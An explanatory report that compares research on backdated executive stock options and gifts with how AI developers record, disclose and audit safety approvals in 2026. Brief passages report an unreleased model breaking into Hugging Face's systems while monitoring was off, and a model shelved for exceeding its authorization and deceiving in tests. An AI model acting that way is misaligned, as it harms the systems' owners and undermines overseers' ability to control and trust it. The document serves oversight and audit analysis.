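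David Cicero (2009), in *The Manipulation of Executive Stock Option Exercise Strategies*, studied the years before the two-day filing rule and found that, as predicted, reported exercise dates tended to fall at low prices when executives kept their shares and at high prices when they handed shares to the company. Dan Dhaliwal, Merle Erickson and Shane Heitzman (2009), in *Taxes and the Backdating of Stock Option Exercise Dates*, also concluded that some chief executives had backdated exercises to save tax.

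This evidence is persuasive because the patterns are opposite. Volatile markets or a bias in measuring returns might create a false V, but neither would invert it just because an executive paid in shares. Inside knowledge could, since an executive who expected the price to fall would want to hand over shares first. Cicero concluded that executives had used both inside knowledge and false dates. They had less scope to backdate exercises followed by a sale on the market, because the broker had a record of the sale.

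### Share gifts dated at high prices

An American who gives long-held shares to charity can usually deduct their market value on the day of the gift and pays no tax on the gain. An executive who gave away 10,000 shares when the price was $30, but dated the gift to a day when it was $40, would deduct an extra $100,000 and save $35,000 in tax at a 35% rate. The charity receives the same shares either way, so the cost falls on other taxpayers.

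The two-day reporting rule of 2002 did not cover gifts. Insiders could still report them on the annual Form 5, so anyone backdating a gift had up to a year of prices to choose from.

Yermack, whose 1997 paper had begun the study of well-timed option grants, examined large gifts of shares by chairmen and chief executives in *Deductio' ad Absurdum* (2009). Share prices often dropped sharply just after the gifts, particularly when executives gave to their own family foundations. Reporting delays and the time of year of the gifts suggested to Yermack that some of the dates were false. An independent charity has its own record of when it received the shares and no reason to change it, but a donor who runs the foundation may control both sets of records.

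A fall in price after a gift can also mean that the donor knew bad news was coming. In *Insider Giving* (2021), Avci, Schipani, Seyhun and Andrew Verstein found evidence of both backdating and giving on inside information in transactions going back to 1986. Large outside shareholders also timed their gifts well, and the authors suspected that companies had leaked information to them. The law was more forgiving of gifts than of sales, so an insider who could not lawfully sell before bad news might give the shares away and take a tax deduction based on the price before the news.

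The SEC closed the reporting gap for gifts when it adopted the grant-timing rule in December 2022. Since 27 February 2023, insiders have had to report gifts on Form 4 within two business days. The SEC also warned that a gift could amount to insider trading if the donor had inside information and knew, or recklessly ignored, that the recipient would sell before the information became public. With the new deadline, researchers can test gifts the way Heron and Lie tested option grants.

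### How much manipulation remained

Backdating declined most for top executives' own grants. At larger companies in the two and a half years before August 2002, the stock's fall before a grant and rise after it added up to 9.3 percentage points over about 60 trading days. After the scandal, the combined fall and rise around large scheduled grants was 3.0 points over 180 days. The samples differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that executives gain much less from influencing the stock price around a fixed grant date than they could from changing the date.

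Avci, Schipani and Seyhun were less optimistic, concluding that manipulation was "alive and well", according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They studied more than a million grants from 2008 to 2014 and found that share prices rose by between 5% and 8% over the 90 business days after the grant, with the largest rises after grants that companies had reported late. They estimated that timing manipulation had raised executives' compensation by about 6%.

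Backdating would produce the larger rise seen after late reports, but the overall rise is weaker evidence of it. The researchers adjusted for market movements, but if they simply subtracted the market's return, risky shares would appear to beat the market whenever it rose, as it did strongly for most of those years. A share that usually moves 1.5% for each 1% move in the market would gain 15% when the market gained 10%, and so appear to have an abnormal return of 5%.

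Only some of the misconduct shifted to other practices after the scandal. Executives did not turn to exercise backdating as a substitute for grant backdating, because both happened in the same years and the same reporting deadline made both harder. Falsifying gift dates was also an old practice, and it continued because the deadline did not cover gifts. The clearest shift was to managing news around scheduled grants, since the reform let executives know the grant dates in advance. Even so, Aboody and Kasznik's findings on forecasts suggest that some executives were already doing this in the 1990s.

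### Enforcement and disclosure rules up to December 2026

The two-day deadline is effective only if late reports are punished, which the SEC had rarely done by itself before 2005. In September 2014 it announced charges against 34 people and companies over late reports of insiders' transactions and large shareholdings, and 33 of them settled for a total of $2.6 million. In a similar sweep in September 2024, 23 people and companies agreed to pay more than $3.8 million, an average of about $165,000 each. The SEC did not have to prove that the late filing was intentional. These penalties make it riskier to backdate a transaction by a long period, but they do not apply to a false date reported within two days.

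Until March 2026, directors and officers of many foreign companies with shares registered in the United States did not have to file these reports. Congress changed that with the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act of 18 December 2025. The SEC adopted the rules on 27 February 2026, and the duty to file Forms 3, 4 and 5 began on 18 March, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Section 16(a) Reporting* (2026). Researchers can now compare returns with reporting lags at these companies too.

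Orrick's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Implementing the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act* (2026) sets out the limits of the extension. Shareholders with more than 10% of a foreign company do not have to report. Unlike their American counterparts, the company's directors and officers do not have to hand over profits from buying and selling its shares within six months.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed reducing executive pay disclosure by letting smaller companies, about 81% of all public companies, file simpler reports, according to LexBlog. Heron and Lie had estimated that manipulation was more common at companies worth less than $100 million than at those worth over $1 billion.

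A broader proposal followed on 13 November. It would have most companies report the pay of two top executives instead of five or more, according to the SEC (2026). It would also remove a list of 15 example topics that companies use when explaining their pay decisions, including one from 2006 on how they decide when to grant options.

The SEC's proposal would replace all the existing compensation tables with three new ones, eliminating the table that shows the decision date when it differs from the grant date. One new table would track each award from grant until the executive exercises it or it lapses, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). That could make it easier to see what an option eventually paid. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*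 (2026), companies would still have to disclose any material information from the old tables, but they would have more discretion to decide what is material and how to present it.

*Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (SEC, 2026) does not list Form 4 among the forms to be amended. The filings used in the reporting-lag tests would therefore continue, including those for executives who no longer appeared in the pay tables. The existing pay rules, including the 2022 grant-timing disclosures, still apply to proxy statements in 2027. If the SEC adopts the November proposal in 2027, companies with calendar fiscal years will first have to follow it in 2029.

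## How AI developers record safety approvals in 2026

When an American executive receives stock options, the SEC gets a standard form that states the grant date. AI developers have no such form for the decision to release a new model. The largest developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. A safety approval is a developer's recorded decision that a model may be deployed, or trained further, under its framework. The frameworks have much in common, including rules on when to run tests and how to oversee compliance, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks differ in who approves a model and what the public learns about it.

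### Who recommends and who decides

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs automated tests on each new frontier model before release and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, and the chief executive decides.

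The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so an approval without a recommendation would not necessarily break the rules. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the board's safety committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

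This procedure may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had found that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its main approval to a report that covers many models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. Only afterwards do they inform the board and the Long-Term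 Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern Anthropic. However, the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the danger unavoidable anyway.

Anthropic can release models between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. If it has deployed a model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This explanation is written with hindsight, but it misleads nobody because the report is not presented as if it were written at the time of the decision.

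Google DeepMind uses a "safety case", a written argument that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can become generally available only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate.

### From the last test to the published report

The table follows an imaginary model through a procedure like OpenAI's. The dates are invented.

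| Step | Date | What outsiders learn | How the record could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final tests finish | 10 March | The results, but not necessarily the date | Staff list a test as finished while it is still running |
| Advisers recommend release | 12 March | Perhaps the reasoning | Someone writes up a meeting that never took place |
| Chief executive signs | 13 March | Only that the company went ahead | The signature came before 10 March, or after the release with an earlier date |
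| Public release | 16 March | The date | Difficult to falsify, because users can see the model |
| Report published | 16 March | The date | Someone edits the report later without saying so |

An internal release is easier to misdate than a public one because the public cannot see it, and developers may use a powerful model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so one model may need several decisions, most of which the public would not see.

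In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and the reasoning behind a major deployment, but not the date of the sign-off. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe risks as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The two executives who approve a report could have done so on any of several days around that date.

OpenAI has sometimes dated its safety findings precisely. It announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could no longer rule out Astra having reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold. Both were findings about the model's capabilities, not approvals to release it.

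More people see the internal documents. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and, about once a year, commissions an outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

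### Backdated, pre-signed and honestly incomplete approvals

An approval is backdated if someone signs it after the date it bears, and pre-signed if someone signs it before the evidence it cites is complete. The next table gives examples for the same imaginary model, which the company released on 16 March.

| Approval | Evidence complete | Actually signed | Date on the document |
|---|---|---|---|
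| Honest | 10 March | 13 March | 13 March |
| Backdated | 10 March | 20 March | 13 March |
| Pre-signed | 10 March | 6 March | 6 March or later |
| Backdated and pre-signed | 24 March | 20 March | 13 March |
| Honest, on incomplete evidence | 24 March | 13 March | 13 March, with the unfinished test named |

A backdated approval hides that the company released the model without approval. It resembles the option consents that directors signed weeks after their "as of" dates. A pre-signed approval may carry its true date, but its claim that the signer relied on the test results is false, because the tests had not finished.

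An approval based on incomplete evidence can be honest. No test program rules out every danger, and OpenAI's framework allows for "holistic judgment" on the evidence available. If the chief executive writes on 13 March that one biology test is still running and explains why the release can go ahead, the record is true even if the decision is reckless. An approval that takes effect only if the model passes the last test is also honest, provided that somebody checks the result before the release.

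Late paperwork is a harder case. Executives might agree to a release by telephone on 13 March and sign the document a week later, as some boards did with option grants. The document misleads nobody if it gives both dates, but if it gives only 13 March, it is backdated under the definition above, even though the decision was real and the motive was innocent.

It can also be unclear when the evidence was complete. OpenAI may test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Under its framework, a model derived from one below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. An approval could therefore rest on tests of an earlier version without being pre-signed, or signed before the evidence was complete. But if staff can drop an unfinished test from the list of required evidence after the approval, they can make a pre-signed approval look honest. To tell the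 two apart, an investigator would need to know which tests the company required on the day of the signature.

Option backdaters wanted a day with a low share price, but a false approval date only has to fall on the right side of another event, such as the release. In the example, 12 or 14 March would work as well as 13 March.

### What developers must file, and when

California's *SB 53* (2025), which regulates the most powerful AI models, has applied since 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the release date. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize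 their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, update it every year and report risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). The framework must explain how the developer reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law covers the approval procedure, but it doesn't require a developer to file the approval of any particular model or disclose when someone signed it.

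A false approval date could still be illegal in California. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company would probably break that rule if it used a backdated document to assure the public that it had followed its framework, but might not if it kept the document internal.

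New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the model's release date, languages and intended uses among the transparency report's contents, but no date of approval.

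The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the approval itself. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed, but the code does not require the company to submit the signed approval.

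The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU, commits the company to writing a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

| Rules | Document | Deadline | Recipient | Is the approval covered? |
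|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Public | No |
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Review at least once a year | Public | The general procedure only |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if harm is imminent | No |
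| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework and transparency report | As in California | Public | As in California |
| EU code | Model Report | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | AI Office | The reasons and how the company decided |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists the incident deadlines. None of the deadlines in the table runs from the approval date, whereas the two-day deadline for Form 4 runs from the stated grant date. A developer that publishes its report on release day meets California's deadline whether the chief executive signed a week before or after the release.

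### Disputes over approvals

The best-known dispute was over safety approvals that were never given. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

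Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it. Hagey also reports that Altman said the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review, but that OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying so when asked.

When Toner publicly criticized Altman in 2024, OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and concluded that product safety concerns were not the reason for it. His reply did not address whether the GPT-4 enhancements had been approved.

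These accounts show why someone might want to falsify a date, though nobody in them did. If someone had backdated approval papers for the other two enhancements, Toner would have found three approvals when she asked for proof.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 came closer to a pre-signed approval, although a fixed launch date only puts pressure on whoever has to sign. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing into about a week to meet the date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team said the week had been long enough to complete the tests, but was not the best way to do them.

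The disputes of 2026 have been more about the people and precautions behind approvals than about how the approvals were recorded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted that its new monitoring had not been running on the model responsible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That is a misjudgment of the evidence, and there is no sign of a false record.

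None of these disputes produced proof that an approval was backdated or signed in advance. This is only weak evidence that developers' records are accurate, because the documents they publish would not normally show either practice.

At least one model has failed to get approval. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users about its work, as quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported the model had also been more deceptive in tests.

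The refusal suggests that OpenAI's tests can stop a release even when a launch is only weeks away. But OpenAI confirmed it only after the Journal reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so a company can reject a model without publishing anything. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often developers refuse approval or how long they usually take to decide.

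## Which tests could reveal backdated or pre-signed AI safety approvals

Several features of the options market let finance researchers detect backdating from public data, and AI safety approvals have few of them.

| What helped | Option grants | AI safety approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A record that the company could not rewrite | A share price for every trading day | A few dates, such as the release |
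| A motive that left a trace | False dates fell at low prices | False dates fall before the release, but so do honest ones |
| Many events | 39,888 grants in one study | Few, and mostly unpublished |
| A rule change | A two-day deadline that ran from the grant date | New laws, but no deadline that runs from the approval |

### Dates that outsiders also know

Researchers could compare any grant date a company chose with its share prices. For an AI approval, the nearest substitute is a date that someone outside the developer also recorded. The release date is the most reliable of these, because users notice a new model. But it can only expose an approval dated after the release, and anyone forging an approval would choose an earlier date.

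Outside testers' records are more useful. Suppose an approval dated 13 March relies on a tester's report, but emails show that the tester sent it on 18 March. Then someone either signed the approval before seeing the report, or wrote the approval after the report arrived and backdated it.

More records of this kind should exist from late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. The developer still controls when testers get access and what they see, so the absence of a tester's record proves little.

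A filing about something else could contradict the date on an approval, because regulators know when they received the filing. Brooks Automation's June 2000 report cast doubt on Robert Therrien's grant in a similar way, by omitting it. If a developer told California on 20 March that it was still assessing a model, an approval of that model dated 13 March would need explaining.

Developers have published no history of approval dates, so the new state laws do not provide a before-and-after test. Heron and Lie could compare option grants from before and after August 2002 because older filings contained enough information to infer the grant dates.

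Auditors might be able to reconstruct an approval's history. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. A developer also has time to tidy its records before an auditor arrives.

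### How many approvals a statistical test would need

Heron and Lie estimated the fraction of manipulated grants as p = 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction of grants whose return was lower after the grant date than before it. With n independent grants, the standard error of q is √(q(1 − q) ÷ n), which is about 0.5 ÷ √n when q is close to one half. The formula multiplies q by two, so the error doubles as well:

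standard error of p ≈ 1 ÷ √n

The last column of the table shows the smallest estimate that is two standard errors above zero, the usual minimum for ruling out chance.

| Events | Standard error of p | Smallest estimate that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 39,888 | 0.5 points | 1.0% |
| 216 | 6.8 points | 13.6% |
| 50 | 14 points | 28% |
| 10 | 32 points | 63% |

Heron and Lie estimated that 13.6% of option grants overall were manipulated. If AI safety approvals were manipulated at the same rate, a study of 216 approvals would have about an even chance of detecting it, because estimates vary from sample to sample and about half would fall below 13.6%, too low to count as detection at that sample size. Raising the chance to four in five would take about 440 approvals. If the six companies in the White House agreement each approved ten models a year, they would need more than seven years to produce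 that many, and the pooled result would not show which company was responsible.

The formula assumes that honest grants split about evenly, but nobody knows what an honest set of approvals looks like, and more data would not solve this. If 70% of approvals fell in the last two days before release, a researcher could not tell whether that was too many.

However, AI safety approvals are few enough that an auditor with access could examine every one a developer has ever made, which would have been impossible with the paperwork for 39,888 grants. A single record can also be proved false without statistics, as Richard Geruson's supposed start date at Brocade was.

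### Four tests on an invented log

The log below covers ten imaginary approvals by one developer. Day numbers are relative to each model's release, so −2 means two days before it. The log relies on two arrangements that no law requires. The developer sends every signed approval to an outside custodian, who records when it arrives. An auditor then counts the anachronisms in each approval, meaning details nobody could have known on its stated date, such as a test score from the following week.

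| Approval | Tests finished | Date on approval | Custodian received it | Filing delay in days | Anachronisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −9 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −6 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −20 | −15 | −13 | 2 | 0 |
| E | −4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| G | −8 | −1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| H | −3 | −2 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| I | −7 | −1 | 20 | 21 | 2 |
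| J | 6 | −1 | 29 | 30 | 3 |

One test compares the date on each approval with the date its tests finished. Approvals F and J are both dated before their tests finished. The custodian received F three days before the tests ended, so somebody must have signed it without the full results. J is less clear because it arrived 23 days after its tests ended. Somebody may have signed it early, or may have signed it after the tests and backdated it. Anachronisms can help distinguish the two, because if J quotes a score that came out on day 6, somebody wrote that passage on day 6 or later.

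F and J could both be innocent. F may be an honest approval based on incomplete evidence, or the late test may not have been required. In J, somebody may have added the score to an approval that an executive had honestly signed before the release. This check also misses backdating whenever the evidence was complete in time, so G, H and I pass.

**Approvals bunched just before release.** Eight of the ten approvals are dated within two days before the release. Ordinary planning could explain this, because a company that is ready to launch will normally do so soon after approving the model, and a planned launch date gives people a deadline for the paperwork. If each date were equally likely to fall on any of the 15 days before the release, the probability of at least eight falling in the last two would be about 1 in 286,000, but that figure is worthless as evidence because nobody expects the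 gap between approval and release to be random. The NERA economists' objection to using random dates as a benchmark for option grants is much stronger here.

Comparing approvals within the log is fairer. All four late-filed approvals are dated within two days of the release, compared with four of the six that the developer filed promptly. Chance could explain this difference, because eight approvals picked at random from the ten would include all four late ones one time in three.

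**Discrepancies that grow with filing delay.** Heron and Lie found that the V-shaped price pattern deepened as companies took longer to file. Anachronisms in approvals could show a similar trend, since a person who writes an approval weeks after its stated date knows more that they might include by mistake. In the log, the six approvals filed within two days contain no anachronisms. The other four contain between one and three each, and the number tends to rise with the delay. If anachronisms were unrelated to delay, the chance that the four approvals containing them would be the four slowest is 1 in 210. Ten approvals can therefore be enough to detect a pattern this sharp, although real records would rarely be so neat.

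Ordinary editing could produce the same pattern. If staff keep correcting a document until they send it, a longer delay gives them more time to add new information. The approval for a complicated model might also take longer to file and have messier paperwork. Saved versions of the document could show whether an executive signed it before the additions. Approval F passes this test because the developer filed it promptly and it contains no information from after its stated date.

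**Absence of refusals.** The log contains ten approvals and no refusals, which is weak evidence that executives signed whatever they received. An honest process that refused one model in ten would still approve ten in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). That probability would fall below 5% only after 29 approvals without a refusal.

Staff may also fix or withdraw a weak model before anyone asks for approval, so a careful developer could have no formal refusals. Changes made after the test results arrived may be more revealing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses the public evidence of how companies have responded to outside evaluations. If results never led a developer to delay a launch or add a safeguard, the approval may be a formality. That would be a serious failing, but it would not show that anyone had signed before the tests finished.

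### WoSign's backdated certificates

In 2016, investigators caught a Chinese company, WoSign, backdating digital records. The false date only had to fall before a deadline, as it would on a backdated safety approval.

WoSign was a certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The authority signs each certificate and chooses its start date. Many certificates relied on a method called SHA-1, which was no longer secure, so industry rules banned authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. An authority could evade the ban by signing a certificate in 2016 and dating it December 2015.

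Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* reproduces an early warning that Christiaan Ottow posted on a Mozilla forum on 1 July 2016. A researcher had changed one setting in a request to StartCom, a certificate authority that WoSign had bought, and obtained two new SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated 20 December 2015.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then looked for others. Its report on the investigation, *WoSign and StartCom*, identifies 62 certificates with that date, including the researcher's two. That date was a Sunday, and WoSign's staff appeared to issue this type of certificate by hand on working days. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* counts 939 certificates of this type. Apart from the 62, only 17 had weekend dates, and four of those were dated on a Sunday that was an official working day in China.

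The 62 certificates also had start times spread across all 24 hours, whereas other certificates of the type almost always had start times during Chinese working hours, with a visible gap for lunch. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that staff had come in on a Sunday and worked around the clock. This comparison is stronger than one with random dates because it uses the company's own habits as the benchmark.

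Mozilla had proof that WoSign had backdated six certificates. They contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, so the timestamps must have existed before WoSign signed the certificates. One certificate had a start date of 20 December 2015 but a timestamp of 18 January 2016, so WoSign could not have signed it before 18 January.

The timestamps on the six certificates came 10 to 28 days after the start date. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with embedded timestamps, and the gap was at most 51 hours for the others and under three hours for most of them.

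Dates from outside sources can expose a single backdated record, as in the case of Tyro, an Australian payments company. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a replacement from StartCom appeared in a public log with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade. Mozilla found it more plausible that StartCom had backdated the certificate than that Tyro had bought it six months early, from a company it had never used before, and left it unused until the old one expired.

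WoSign conceded only the cases in which outsiders had direct evidence. It blamed the six provable cases on delays and a software bug, and accepted that the researcher's two certificates were improper. It disputed the cases that rested on the pattern, maintaining that it had validly issued those certificates in 2015.

In October 2016, Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* announced that Firefox would stop trusting new certificates from both companies. Firefox would identify new certificates by their start dates, which WoSign had falsified before, so Mozilla threatened to withdraw all trust permanently if it found more backdating. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor, which had missed several other problems. Mozilla had earlier proposed requiring any certificate from a readmitted WoSign to carry timestamps from at least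 two logs outside the company's control.

Someone investigating AI approvals would have neither the public log nor hundreds of ordinary records for comparison. A developer could provide an equivalent to the log by having an outside service timestamp each approval.

### What a timestamp can prove

An outside timestamp on a signed approval proves that the approval existed by a certain time. If an approval dated 13 March has a timestamp from 14 March, nobody can have backdated it by more than a day. Prompt filing also limits backdating, as the two-day filing rule did for stock options.

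Neither a timestamp nor a filing deadline shows that the evidence came before the signature. The imaginary approval that an executive pre-signed on 6 March, for instance, could have a genuine timestamp from that afternoon, four days before the tests finished. A strict filing deadline would not discourage pre-signing, because a person who signs before the evidence arrives can easily file on time. It might even encourage pre-signing, if executives signed early to avoid being late.

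A signed approval can show that the evidence came first only if it contains something from that evidence, as WoSign's certificates contained timestamps. A developer could include a fingerprint, or hash, of the test report, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one digit in the report changes the fingerprint, and with a secure method nobody can in practice work out the fingerprint of a report that does not exist yet. If the approval includes the fingerprint of the finished report, it must have been signed after the report was finished.

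The two methods can be combined to narrow down the time of signing:

1. The test report is finished, and an outside service timestamps it at 3 p.m. on 10 March.
2. The developer puts the report's fingerprint and that timestamp into the approval.
3. The executive signs the approval.
4. The service timestamps the signed approval at 11 a.m. on 13 March.

The executive must have signed between 3 p.m. on 10 March and 11 a.m. on 13 March. Approval F could not have passed this check if the report had to include the final results.

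A fingerprint identifies a file but cannot show whether the file is complete. Staff could finish the report while a test was still running and leave that test out. Including fingerprints of the raw results in the report would make the results harder to invent or alter later, but an auditor would still need a list, fixed in advance, of the tests the report had to cover.

A fingerprint also doesn't show that anyone read the report, since signing software can insert it automatically. A record of who opened the file and when would help a little, although an executive could leave it open all afternoon without reading it. If an executive opened a 200-page report at 10:58 and signed at 11:00, an auditor would have reason to ask whether they had read it.

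The decision could also have come long before the signature. Executives might decide in February to launch, wait for the tests to finish in March, and then sign the approval. Every date would be accurate, but the test results would not have affected the decision. Only emails, meeting notes or witnesses could reveal that.

### What auditors could check

Outside reviewers could answer many of these questions from a developer's internal records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists material they could ask for, including approval emails, request tickets, system logs and test results. Someone falsifying an approval would have to make all of these agree. Reviewers could also ask outside organizations whether and how the developer consulted them.

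The same paper warns that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. The instruction at Brocade to avoid an "audit trail" had the same aim. The paper also notes that auditors have a financial reason to keep large clients happy, though they also have reputations to protect.

One approach in the paper has the reviewer test a random selection of a company's safety procedures. The invented log has only ten approvals, so sampling would save too little work to justify what it could miss. A reviewer who picked three at random would miss both F and J 47% of the time.

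How much an audit can detect depends on how far the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors see of the company's decisions | Could they detect deliberate deception? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited documents and interviews with key staff | No | $300,000–$600,000 |
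| 2 | Decision records, release checklists and escalation logs | Not if it is sophisticated | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Major decisions as they happen | Mostly | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Yes, except by entirely new methods | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at that level would rerun a sample of the company's tests, which could confirm the results but would not show that they existed when the executive signed. Auditors at the third level would largely avoid this problem because they would watch decisions being made and would not have to reconstruct the dates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

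Reviews in 2026 varied widely in how much access reviewers had. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only such a report can judge whether its argument is sound, but they cannot tell when anyone approved it.

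METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by then. METR disagreed about what the evidence meant and did not suggest that a date was false. Still, an outsider can check a judgment this way only if the developer has tied it to a particular day.

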